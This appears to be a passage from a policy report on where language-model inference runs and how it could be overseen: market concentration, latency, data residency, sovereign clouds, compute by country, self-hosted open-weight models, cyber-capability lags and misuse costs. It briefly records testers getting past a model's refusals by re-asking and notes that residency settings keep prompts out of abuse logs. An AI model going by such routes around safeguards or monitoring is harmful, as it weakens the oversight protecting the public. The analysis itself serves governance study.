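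The Chinese share on OpenRouter is based on who trained the models, and other companies may serve them. An American host can run a DeepSeek model on American chips without DeepSeek receiving the prompts. A government could regulate that host like any other company in its territory, but regulating any one host would reach only some of the model's users.

### Two concentration figures

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index used above for chip owners can also be applied to developers of frontier closed models, using annualised revenue to calculate their shares. Anthropic's revenue is $65 billion and OpenAI's is $40 billion. Google doesn't report Gemini revenue separately, so its share has to be a guess. If Google earns between $10 billion and $40 billion a year from Gemini, the index is between about 3,500 and 4,500, equivalent to a market of two or three companies of equal size.

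Comscore's prompt shares give a similar result. ChatGPT and Gemini contribute 3,400 points, and the other five assistants add between 80 and 400, depending on how the remaining 20% of prompts is split among them. A few companies dominate the market by both measures, though a different company leads in each.

Counting providers instead of developers lowers the first figure. If a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from requests that cloud providers handle, and all of that is counted as Amazon's for simplicity, the index falls to between 2,800 and 3,300. This estimate leaves out Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, for which there is no revenue figure.

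For all language models, the nearest available total is Exponential View's estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Anthropic then has 32.5% and OpenAI 20%, which together contribute 1,456 points. If no other company is larger than OpenAI, the rest of the market adds at most 856:

$$1{,}456 \le \text{HHI} \le 2{,}312$$

That is equivalent to a market of four to seven companies of equal size. The $200 billion includes products that generate images and video, so the figure for language models alone is probably somewhat higher. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives a much higher share than the 52.5% here because it counts only start-ups, which excludes Google and Microsoft.

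The index is lower for the whole market because the other $95 billion goes to many kinds of company, among them Google, the cloud companies and Chinese developers. In tokens the difference would be larger still, because cheap models produce far more text for each dollar. For any two groups of providers:

$$\frac{\text{tokens}_A}{\text{tokens}_B} = \frac{\text{revenue}_A}{\text{revenue}_B} \times \frac{\text{price per token}_B}{\text{price per token}_A}$$

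China's six leading firms have a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they charge a tenth as much per token, they sell as many tokens, and if they charge a fiftieth as much, they sell five times as many. Some of the Chinese firms' revenue comes from things other than selling tokens, which would make these ratios too high, but the firms also give away a lot of use, which would make the ratios too low.

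The higher index is the better guide to high-stakes inference as long as the closed models are clearly more capable than the rest, but their lead is not large. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks.

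## Mapping where inference runs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell inference that can run anywhere in the world they have idle chips. Customers who want it to run in a particular territory have to request that, and often pay about 10% more. Providers can serve most requests from far away, because sending the data takes far less time than generating the answer. Law, electricity and export controls therefore influence where inference runs more than distance does.

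### The latency budget

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A data centre 6,000 kilometres away, roughly the distance from London to Virginia, adds at least 60 milliseconds to a request and its reply. Real delays are somewhat longer, because cables don't take the shortest path. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 5 seconds for a 500-token answer, so the distance makes the user wait about 1% longer.

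Opening a new encrypted connection typically adds two round trips before the customer can send the prompt. Google Cloud reduces this delay by placing the endpoint of the encrypted connection as close to the customer as it can, even if the model runs elsewhere.

Agents are a harder case because they call the model many times in a row. Suppose an agent makes *n* calls, each producing *k* tokens at *v* tokens a second, with a round trip of *r* seconds. Leaving aside the time to read the prompts:

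$$\text{total time} = n\left(r + \frac{k}{v}\right)$$

The share of time lost to distance depends on the length of each call, not the number of calls. An agent that makes 200 calls of 500 tokens spends 1,000 seconds generating text and 12 seconds waiting for the network. If each call produces only 10 tokens, perhaps to choose which button to click, the agent spends 20 seconds generating and the same 12 seconds waiting. Faster chips increase that share. At 1,000 tokens a second, the short calls would take 2 seconds to generate, and the network would account for 86% of the total time.

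The usual remedy is to run the agent's program beside the model. OpenAI, for example, hosts isolated environments called containers, where a model can run commands and code. Only the first instruction and the final result then need to cross the ocean. This helps less if the agent has to query a database in the customer's office at every step.

The table compares a 60-millisecond delay with the time each kind of work takes or allows. The figures for voice and robotics are illustrative.

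| Use | Time taken or allowed | 60 ms as a share | Where the model can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 500-token answer | 5 seconds | 1% | Anywhere |
| Voice, pause before a reply | 0.5 seconds | 12% | Preferably the same continent |
| Robot making 50 decisions a second | 0.02 seconds | 300% | In the robot or close by |
| Agent, 200 calls of 500 tokens | 1,000 seconds | 1% | Anywhere |
| Agent, 200 calls of 10 tokens | 20 seconds | 60% | Near the agent's tools |
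| Overnight batch | 24 hours | almost nothing | Anywhere |

TechRadar's *What is AI inference at the edge* recommends a network delay below 50 milliseconds for most applications that need near-instant responses. In 50 milliseconds a signal can reach a data centre 5,000 kilometres away and return, so even voice services rarely need a site in the same city. A robot does need a site that close. If its model takes 15 of the 20 milliseconds available for each decision, the signal has 5 milliseconds for the round trip, which allows 500 kilometres each way at the very most. A car on a motorway travels almost two metres in 60 milliseconds, which is one reason to put the model in the vehicle.

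At the other extreme, Microsoft sells batch processing at half the normal price and aims to return results within 24 hours. It can send these jobs to any region with idle chips. Even Akamai, which sells computing close to users, describes large-scale inference as only moderately sensitive to delay and reserves its nearest sites for real-time decisions. Long agent tasks and batches, which can run almost anywhere, are also more plausible tools for serious misuse than a voice assistant.

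### Data residency

Some customers can't have their data processed in just any country with spare chips, because a law or contract requires them to store or process it in a given territory. This requirement is called data residency. The law is often less strict about location than people assume. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, puts conditions on sending personal data outside the bloc but does not generally forbid it. Rules for defence work are stricter, and Microsoft limits inference on its cloud for the US government to two regions, in Arizona and Virginia.

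Companies also set their own rules about where inference runs. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* describes a US-based global organisation whose compliance team required inference for its programmers to run in London. A provider can accept a request in one country and process it in another, so a London address for the service was not enough.

A provider's promise to store data in a region is also weak evidence that it runs inference there. OpenAI began to offer storage in Europe in February 2025 but, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), did not add European inference for organisations using ChatGPT until January 2026. By November 2026 it offered storage in ten regions and inference in three of them. If a company chooses Japan, for example, OpenAI stores its data there but may process its prompts elsewhere.

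| Service | Territories to which a customer can confine inference | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | US, Europe, United Arab Emirates | 10% for models released since March 2026 |
| Anthropic's API | US | 10% for recent models |
| Amazon Bedrock | US, EU, Asia-Pacific and others | about 11% |
| Google Cloud | US, EU and 11 individual countries, depending on the model | not stated |
| Microsoft Foundry | US, EU, Asia-Pacific or a single region, depending on the model | varies |

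The Amazon figure comes from AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, which saves customers about 10% if they let requests go anywhere. Timewell reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had added an Asia-Pacific zone to its earlier two zones.

Three of the five providers charge nearly the same premium, which roughly indicates how much they value being free to move requests. A bank can easily afford the premium, but a customer with no legal duty has little reason to pay it. Anthropic's API also uses the global setting by default. Much of the traffic therefore probably has no fixed location, although no provider publishes the proportion.

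Anthropic's *Data residency* lists only two settings for inference, "us" and "global", so a European company that needs European processing has to get Claude through a cloud company. Even that may not keep the processing in Europe. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Claude on Microsoft's cloud had an endpoint in Sweden but ran on a "Global Standard" deployment, so inference could happen anywhere. Microsoft already offered OpenAI's models with processing confined to the EU.

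Regional services also tend to get the best models late. Microsoft releases new models to its global deployments first. In November 2026, OpenAI's API offered three models in the United Arab Emirates, none from the GPT-6 family. Customers who want the most capable model on release day will often have to accept global routing.

The boundaries are loose in other ways too. In May 2026, Microsoft's EU zone covered nine countries, including two outside the EU, Norway and Switzerland, and Microsoft may add more without notice. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises only that the work on graphics chips will stay in the region. Authentication, routing and text extraction from uploaded files may happen elsewhere.

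Data residency can also reduce what a provider records, so a rule meant to protect privacy may make misuse harder to trace. OpenAI's API customers must get approval for special data controls before using any region outside the US, and most of these controls keep prompts and answers out of the logs that OpenAI uses to investigate abuse.

### Sovereign clouds

Governments that want more than a regional setting can buy a sovereign cloud, a service designed to give a country greater control over its data and computing. The Republic of Agora (2025) lists sovereign clouds from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. The weakest kind adds software controls to an ordinary public cloud. A stronger kind is a separate region with its own buildings and systems, and some governments have a private cloud installed in their own data centres. Amazon planned to spend €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign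 Cloud.

Many of these projects are based on the idea that a country should process its residents' data within its borders. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines this idea in the EU's sovereign clouds and Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which presents domestic infrastructure as the only way to remain competitive and independent.

A foreign company that owns a domestic data center still has legal duties to its own government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. A sovereign region run by an American company may therefore be subject to the laws of two countries. Separate ownership and staff can weaken the foreign government's claim to the data, and a system that the customer runs itself weakens it further. This separation also makes oversight harder,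 because a provider's central monitoring may not cover a region designed to work without it.

### How capacity divides among countries

Customs records are the best evidence of where the chips are, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with estimates of domestic production and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US, about 10% in China, and about 18% elsewhere. The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

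Epoch AI's older count of large clusters, from May 2025, gives a similar split, with about three quarters of their performance in the US and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound because so little of China's infrastructure is publicly documented. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide, so the customs-based share looks reasonable.

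These are shares of all AI compute, and nobody has measured inference by country. Some limits follow from simple assumptions, though. Let *q* be the fraction of the world's AI compute that does inference and *r* the fraction outside the US that does. Then:

$$\text{US share of inference} = 1 - \frac{0.28\,r}{q}$$

If inference takes half of the compute in every country, the US has 72% of the world's inference. The true figure may be lower, because the leading American developers do much of their training in the US. If inference takes half of the world's compute (*q*) but 80% of the compute outside the US (*r*), the American share falls to 55%, and China's would be 16% if the 80% applied there too. If *r* were 100%, the US would still have 44%. The US therefore probably hosts more than half of the world's inference, but its lead is less certain than the 72% suggests.

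China's share of inference capacity may also be higher than its share of H100e. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow at arithmetic, including the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet American export limits. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth. Decode speed usually depends on memory bandwidth, so such a chip can be much more useful for inference than its H100e rating suggests.

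Europe has little AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about what OpenAI alone was using a year earlier. It predicts almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, assuming that developers complete most of the projects they have announced.

### Electricity and export rules

Europe's AI compute is mostly in the Nordic countries, which are far from most of its users but have plentiful electricity. Elsewhere, the grid is often the obstacle to building data centres. TechRadar's *Inference pushes AI out of the data center* reports that large projects in Northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for a connection, and that data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity. A provider can avoid some of these waits by dividing inference among smaller sites. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, adds that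 this would reduce a government's ability to influence developers through power plant approvals.

Export rules, by contrast, can keep the chips out of a country however much power it has. Huawei's output falls far short of replacing them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

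The rules restrict the location of chips more than their use. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad, as Epoch AI notes, so some of their demand moves to foreign data centres. Some of the hardware also reaches China despite the rules. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

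So far the export rules have had a clearer effect than power on how capacity is divided between countries. The American share has risen despite long waits for grid connections, which should have pushed new capacity abroad if power were decisive. Power matters more in choosing a site within a country or a region such as Europe. It could matter more between countries if the queues lengthen, and politics may matter more too. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents the location of AI infrastructure as a contest in which democracies have a "narrow window to pull ahead". Governments that agree will have reasons to build at home that are unrelated to where the users are.

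### What a list of sites can show

Researchers can find large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, but these rarely show whether the chips are used for training or inference. Epoch AI says its list of more than 500 clusters covers "AI training and deployment", and it doesn't separate the two. The roof, cooling equipment and power line look much the same in either case, and the operator can reassign the chips without changing any of them. Electricity use might help distinguish them, since inference tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. But global routing and overnight batch jobs smooth out that pattern, and few operators would publish the readings.

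Chip type gives a little more information. The OECD's method sorts cloud regions by whether their chips can support training advanced models or only deploying them. Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford made a similar count, and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries. In nine of those countries, the chips were suitable only for inference. The other 24 had chips good enough for training, but those chips can serve users equally well, so the classification identifies inference sites only where the hardware is weakest.

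Counts of sites also give a poor idea of capacity. Only 26 of the 132 regions (20%) were in the US, although the US has more than 70% of the compute. Stanford HAI (2026) counts data centres of every kind and finds 5,427 in the US, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Both counts may be right, but neither measures inference.

### Physical and corporate concentration

The Oxford count is more useful for comparing where regions are with who runs them. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. At least 61 of the American-run regions must have been outside the US. A US rule that applied to American cloud companies wherever they operate could reach two thirds of the regions, while a rule that applied only on US soil would reach a fifth.

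In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make the same distinction for the whole AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they record, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four activities on its territory and one position held by its own companies. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor territory is enough by itself to give a government control.

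Different countries can hold the two kinds of authority over a single inference request. If a German company calls a model through Amazon's Frankfurt region and chooses global routing, Amazon may process the request in Tokyo while the customer's activity logs stay in Frankfurt. Japan could inspect the Tokyo building, but the chips there would be serving people from many countries. Germany could demand the customer's logs, and the US could require Amazon, which has its headquarters in Seattle, to account for its traffic everywhere.

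Two models in the same cloud may also have different operators. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, but InfoQ reported that Anthropic was the operator for Claude. A regulator would need to know which company was responsible for each model, as well as whose building it ran in.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 775 data centres outside the US to examine the proposal that data centre operators enforce government rules on AI companies. An operator can do this only if it has to obey the government in question and knows enough about its tenant, and a data centre's location doesn't establish either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that even when a cluster's location is known, its users may be in another country, since many rent it remotely.

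Ord warns that spreading inference out will make it harder for governments to keep track of frontier models by watching the largest data centres. They could keep better track by watching the providers instead. Amazon has to know where it sent a request in order to return the answer, and each response from Anthropic's API includes a field indicating where the inference ran. A government with authority over the provider could ask for such records without finding every data centre. A government that has only a data centre in its territory would usually need the cooperation of the provider's home government, or would have to make market access conditional on the provider's consent.

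## Estimating capable inference outside the large clouds

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone can download it and run it on a single rented server with eight chips, in which case no model provider receives the prompts. Smaller models can run on a gaming computer.

Where the model runs determines who could observe such use. On a personal device, only the user handles the request. An organisation with its own servers can log what its staff ask, but outsiders would need its cooperation to see the logs. A company that rents out chips, even Amazon or Google, knows its customer and the bill but normally has no record of the prompts. Self-hosting can therefore happen inside a large cloud without involving any model provider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing inference using evidence from commercial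 providers, and treats local and consumer-hosted models as a limit on what those methods cover.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters, also called weights, fit in the chips' fast memory. The memory they need is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, a trillion parameters take 500 gigabytes (GB) and fit on a server with eight 80 GB chips (640 GB in total). Thirty billion parameters take 15 GB and fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

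Actual files are somewhat larger than this rule predicts. The rule gives 1,400 GB for Kimi K3, but the GPU rental company Hyperstack measured 1,561 GB when it downloaded the model. Nvidia's 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 takes 591 GB, according to *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The files are larger because 4-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the parameters, and developers usually keep some sensitive layers at higher precision. The 640 GB server therefore has about 50 GB left after loading Kimi K2.5, instead of the 140 GB the rule predicts.

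The spare memory has to hold the key-value cache of every conversation in progress:

$$\text{memory} = Np + uLc$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *u* the number of simultaneous conversations, *L* their length in tokens and *c* the cache needed per token. Llama 3 needs 43 GB of cache for 128,000 tokens, so 50 GB would hold only one conversation of that length. Newer designs need much less. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from Kimi K3's published configuration that 69 of the model's 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text, and only 24 keep an index of the whole text.

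| Model | Parameters | Weights | Hardware that can hold it | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 18 GB at 4 bits | One consumer card | 24 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 591 GB at 4 bits | Eight 80 GB chips | 640 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB at 8 bits | Eight Nvidia H200s | 1,128 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB at 8 bits | Sixteen H200s | 2,256 GB |
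| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB at 4 bits | Eight Nvidia B300s | 2,304 GB |

The H200 configurations come from 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on the cost of running these models. It prices a server with eight H200s in China at 1.88 million yuan, or about $265,000, which a medium-sized company could afford. It also reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $3.6 million. But Hyperstack ran the model on eight B300s for $64 an hour, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), the set-up guide from the makers of a popular serving program, lists two H200 servers as a working configuration. Moonshot's figure makes sense for a company with many users, but someone with one project could manage with an eighth as many chips.

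### How fast it runs

Because decode reads the active parameters for every token, the memory bandwidth *B* limits the speed for a single user:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{B}{N_{\text{active}}\,p}$$

Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it reads about 16 GB per token. The DGX Spark, a desktop machine, has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second. A user on the Nvidia forum divided that bandwidth by the 16 GB and got an upper limit of about 17 tokens a second. Another user reported that 4-bit models with 32 billion parameters in total, which also read 16 GB per token, run at 12 tokens a second on one Spark, about 70% of the limit. Kimi K2.5 needs at least five Sparks to fit in memory, and in practice eight, because of how the software divides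 the work.

A consumer card with a bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second could produce at most 67 tokens a second from a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. That is faster than people read. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, which raises the limit tenfold, although other delays would keep the card from reaching it.

For large servers, the formula gives an upper limit far above actual speeds. Kimi K3 reads about 52 GB per token, so 16 current Nvidia chips, at roughly 8,000 GB per second each, could in theory produce about 2,500 tokens a second for one user. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens a second. The chips have to exchange results at every layer, and adding chips doesn't shorten those delays. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass,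 raised the speed to as much as 370 tokens a second.

At Hyperstack's price, 16 chips cost $128 an hour, so a single user getting 370 tokens a second would pay about $96 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). To match that price, a self-hoster would have to run about ten tasks at once without slowing any of them. Self-hosting a light workload therefore makes sense mainly for someone who wants to keep the prompts private.

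### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, and the best closed model had 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so launch-day figures always understate the typical lag.

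Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months, measured daily from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. That is a lenient test, and requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would lengthen the average lag to six months.

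The most recent estimate of the lag in cybersecurity is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The estimate uses an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can build working exploits. A Lyptus Research study, covered by The Decoder, found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 tasks.

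Two government bodies tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, after its release in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. One network has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested both cyber and general abilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives GLM-5.2's lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of general benchmarks.

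| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

So the lag for one model doubles depending on the test. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, the reverse of the usual pattern. The longer cyber lag in October may be due more to two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, than to any special weakness of open models. AISI counted these among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

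Some developers also deliberately limit their models' cyber abilities. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so most of the ability evidently remained. Refusals are a minor obstacle too. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

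### Why benchmarks may flatter the followers

A developer that is behind can narrow the gap on a public benchmark by training on similar problems, which may do little for other work. This is harder on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI expects its own estimate of the lag to be too short for the same reason, and because the leading companies don't always release their best models.

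Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores are similarly uneven. It got 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, where Claude Opus 5.5 got 66.4%. On ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild entire programs, it scored 31.5, against 65.0 for the closed model in the comparison. Willison noted in October that Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro above every closed model except Opus 5.5. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it came 13th on Agent Arena, which judges models by what happens in real users' sessions. That ranking draws on more than 17,500 long sessions and is probably the better guide to how useful the model is in practice.

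Old benchmarks can also hide the gap between leading models and followers once every good model scores close to 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered in each.

Some biases favour the open models, but AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. Still, evidence from private tests and real use suggests that six months is a safer working figure than three for difficult tasks.

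### Models that fit consumer hardware

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched the scores of the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the lag was six or seven months on three of the four measures and twelve on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

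Epoch AI's 2026 scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 by April 2025, which puts the small model about ten months behind. The margin of error is wide, with an interval of 141 to 151 for Qwen. Kimi K2.5, almost thirty times as large and released a month earlier, scored only 148.2. The small difference may mean that developers have become very good at shrinking models, or that they tune small models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI warned of such tuning in 2025 and said the real lag could be somewhat longer.

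Shrinking a much larger model to fit a gaming card works less well. 凤凰网 reports that guides to running the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 on an RTX 4090 relied on heavily compressed versions, which gave poor answers and broke down after a few hundred words. The cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro don't apply to personal devices, because the models AISI tested need a server with at least eight chips. A gaming computer in late 2026 may answer questions about as well as the frontier models of early 2026, but there is much less evidence that it could sustain a long cyberattack.

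### The volume of private inference

Nobody collects token counts from private machines, so any estimate of how many tokens they process depends on assumptions. Chip sales are the best starting point. Outside China and the seven largest owners, about 3.3 million H100e belonged to smaller cloud companies, national AI projects and businesses at the end of 2025.

Suppose that 10% to 40% of those chips were running language models for whoever owned or rented the chips, and the rest were training models, serving them commercially or doing other work. Private inference would then have used 330,000 to 1.3 million H100e, compared with about 3 million for frontier serving. That would make private inference 10% to 30% of the two combined. Customers also self-host on chips rented from the hyperscalers, and every 1% of the hyperscalers' fleets used this way would add 140,000 H100e.

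The private share of tokens is probably lower, because private servers seldom have enough users to fill their batches. If each private chip produced between a fifth and a half as many tokens as a chip at a busy provider, that share would be between 2% and 18%.

Business surveys could provide a check, but a survey of which models companies use, such as Menlo Ventures', doesn't show where they run them. A company that uses DeepSeek may run it on its own server or buy access from a commercial host. If companies used open-weight models for 10% to 30% of their AI work and ran between a fifth and a half of that themselves, the private share would be 2% to 15% of their AI work. This agrees with the chip estimate, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both estimates rest on assumed fractions.

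Device shipments are a weaker guide. Manufacturers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, but a phone with 8 GB of memory can't hold more than 16 billion parameters at 4 bits, even with nothing else running. How much people use the models matters more. The estimate given earlier has providers generating roughly 48 trillion output tokens a day in early 2026. If ten million people each generated 50,000 tokens a day on their own machines, they would add about 1%. For them to add 10%, each would have to run a gaming card at 60 tokens a second for more than two hours a day.

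Private inference therefore probably produces between 2% and 20% of the world's language-model output, though the true figure could lie outside that range. For oversight, the exact share matters less than which models are run privately. An eight-chip server that can hold Kimi K3 provides roughly 20 H100e, so even the low estimate of 330,000 H100e would fill more than 16,000 such servers. If one in a hundred ran a model of that class, about 165 servers would be running one with no provider reading the prompts. That number can also grow without any new release, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

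### Ord's argument about heavy inference

Ord gives a reason to worry less about downloaded weights. If most future gains come from using more compute on each task rather than in training, a person who downloads a model gets only part of its capability and must pay for the inference compute that provides the rest at every use. Open-weight models would then be less useful to their holders and less dangerous. The same would apply to stolen weights, since a thief who wanted to run a model at a leading company's scale would spend far more on inference than the theft had saved in training.

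More inference per task also means fewer copies. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks.

There is good evidence that extra inference improves results. In the Lyptus study, raising the token limit from two million to ten million let GPT-5.3 Codex complete cyber tasks that take a human 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. But ten million tokens would cost at most $100 through Moonshot's API. A self-hoster running only one task on 16 chips would need about seven and a half hours and $960. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, so costs on this scale do not prevent serious work.

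Ord's own rule of thumb even suggests that heavy inference could help the holders of open weights:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{training} + 0.7 \times \text{inference}$$

Someone with a tenfold disadvantage in training compute would need about 27 times as much inference to make up for it. A company with millions of users couldn't afford that, but for a single $10 task it would raise the cost to $270. Ord similarly argues that a user could get around laws that rely on training thresholds by using up to 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks. He sees a limit to this, because many techniques stop improving results past a certain amount of compute, but developers keep raising that amount.

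Falling prices weaken the argument further. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that rate, in less than three years a task using 27 times as much inference would cost no more than the original task does now. Prices may fall more slowly, however, if demand for tokens keeps growing faster than the supply of chips.

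The argument also depends on who pays for the extra inference. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training, where a developer uses a model's long reasoning to produce better training data or a better successor. The developer then pays once, and everyone who downloads the result benefits. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to be an example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's improvement over Kimi K3 to much more reinforcement learning, and the model is no larger. According to 问舟, Moonshot also changed some of the layers to make long conversations cheaper to run.

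Ord's argument is strongest for personal devices. At 60 tokens a second, a gaming card would take almost two days to generate ten million tokens, and more than six months to generate a billion. The argument also applies to anyone trying to run hundreds of thousands of agents at once, since that takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. It gives little reassurance about an organisation that can afford one or two servers and has a single important task.

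## Estimating the inference a high-consequence misuse needs

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network, designed to resist attack, for about $50 of tokens in its fastest run. A population of a million autonomous agents would cost more than $10 billion a year. One calculation covers both cases:

$$\text{cost} = \text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{attempts} \times \text{price per token}$$

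Dividing a misuse's tokens or cost by a provider's total gives the misuse's share of that provider's business. For someone with their own hardware, the estimate uses chip time instead of price.

The number of attempts needed depends on how often they succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes cost per success, a measure proposed by the security firm Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It is high when the token budget is small, because few attempts get far enough to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

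The price per token is harder to choose. The estimates below use $1 per million tokens, counting prompts and cached text, which is probably too high for cheap models and too low for the best ones. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If the attempts used the whole allowance, that is $0.20 to $1.20 per million tokens. Moonshot charges much more than this for Kimi K3.1 Pro's output, $10 per million tokens, probably because most of an agent's tokens are cached input, which costs little.

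For the provider's total, the estimates use Google's API traffic of 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second.

### Advice to one person

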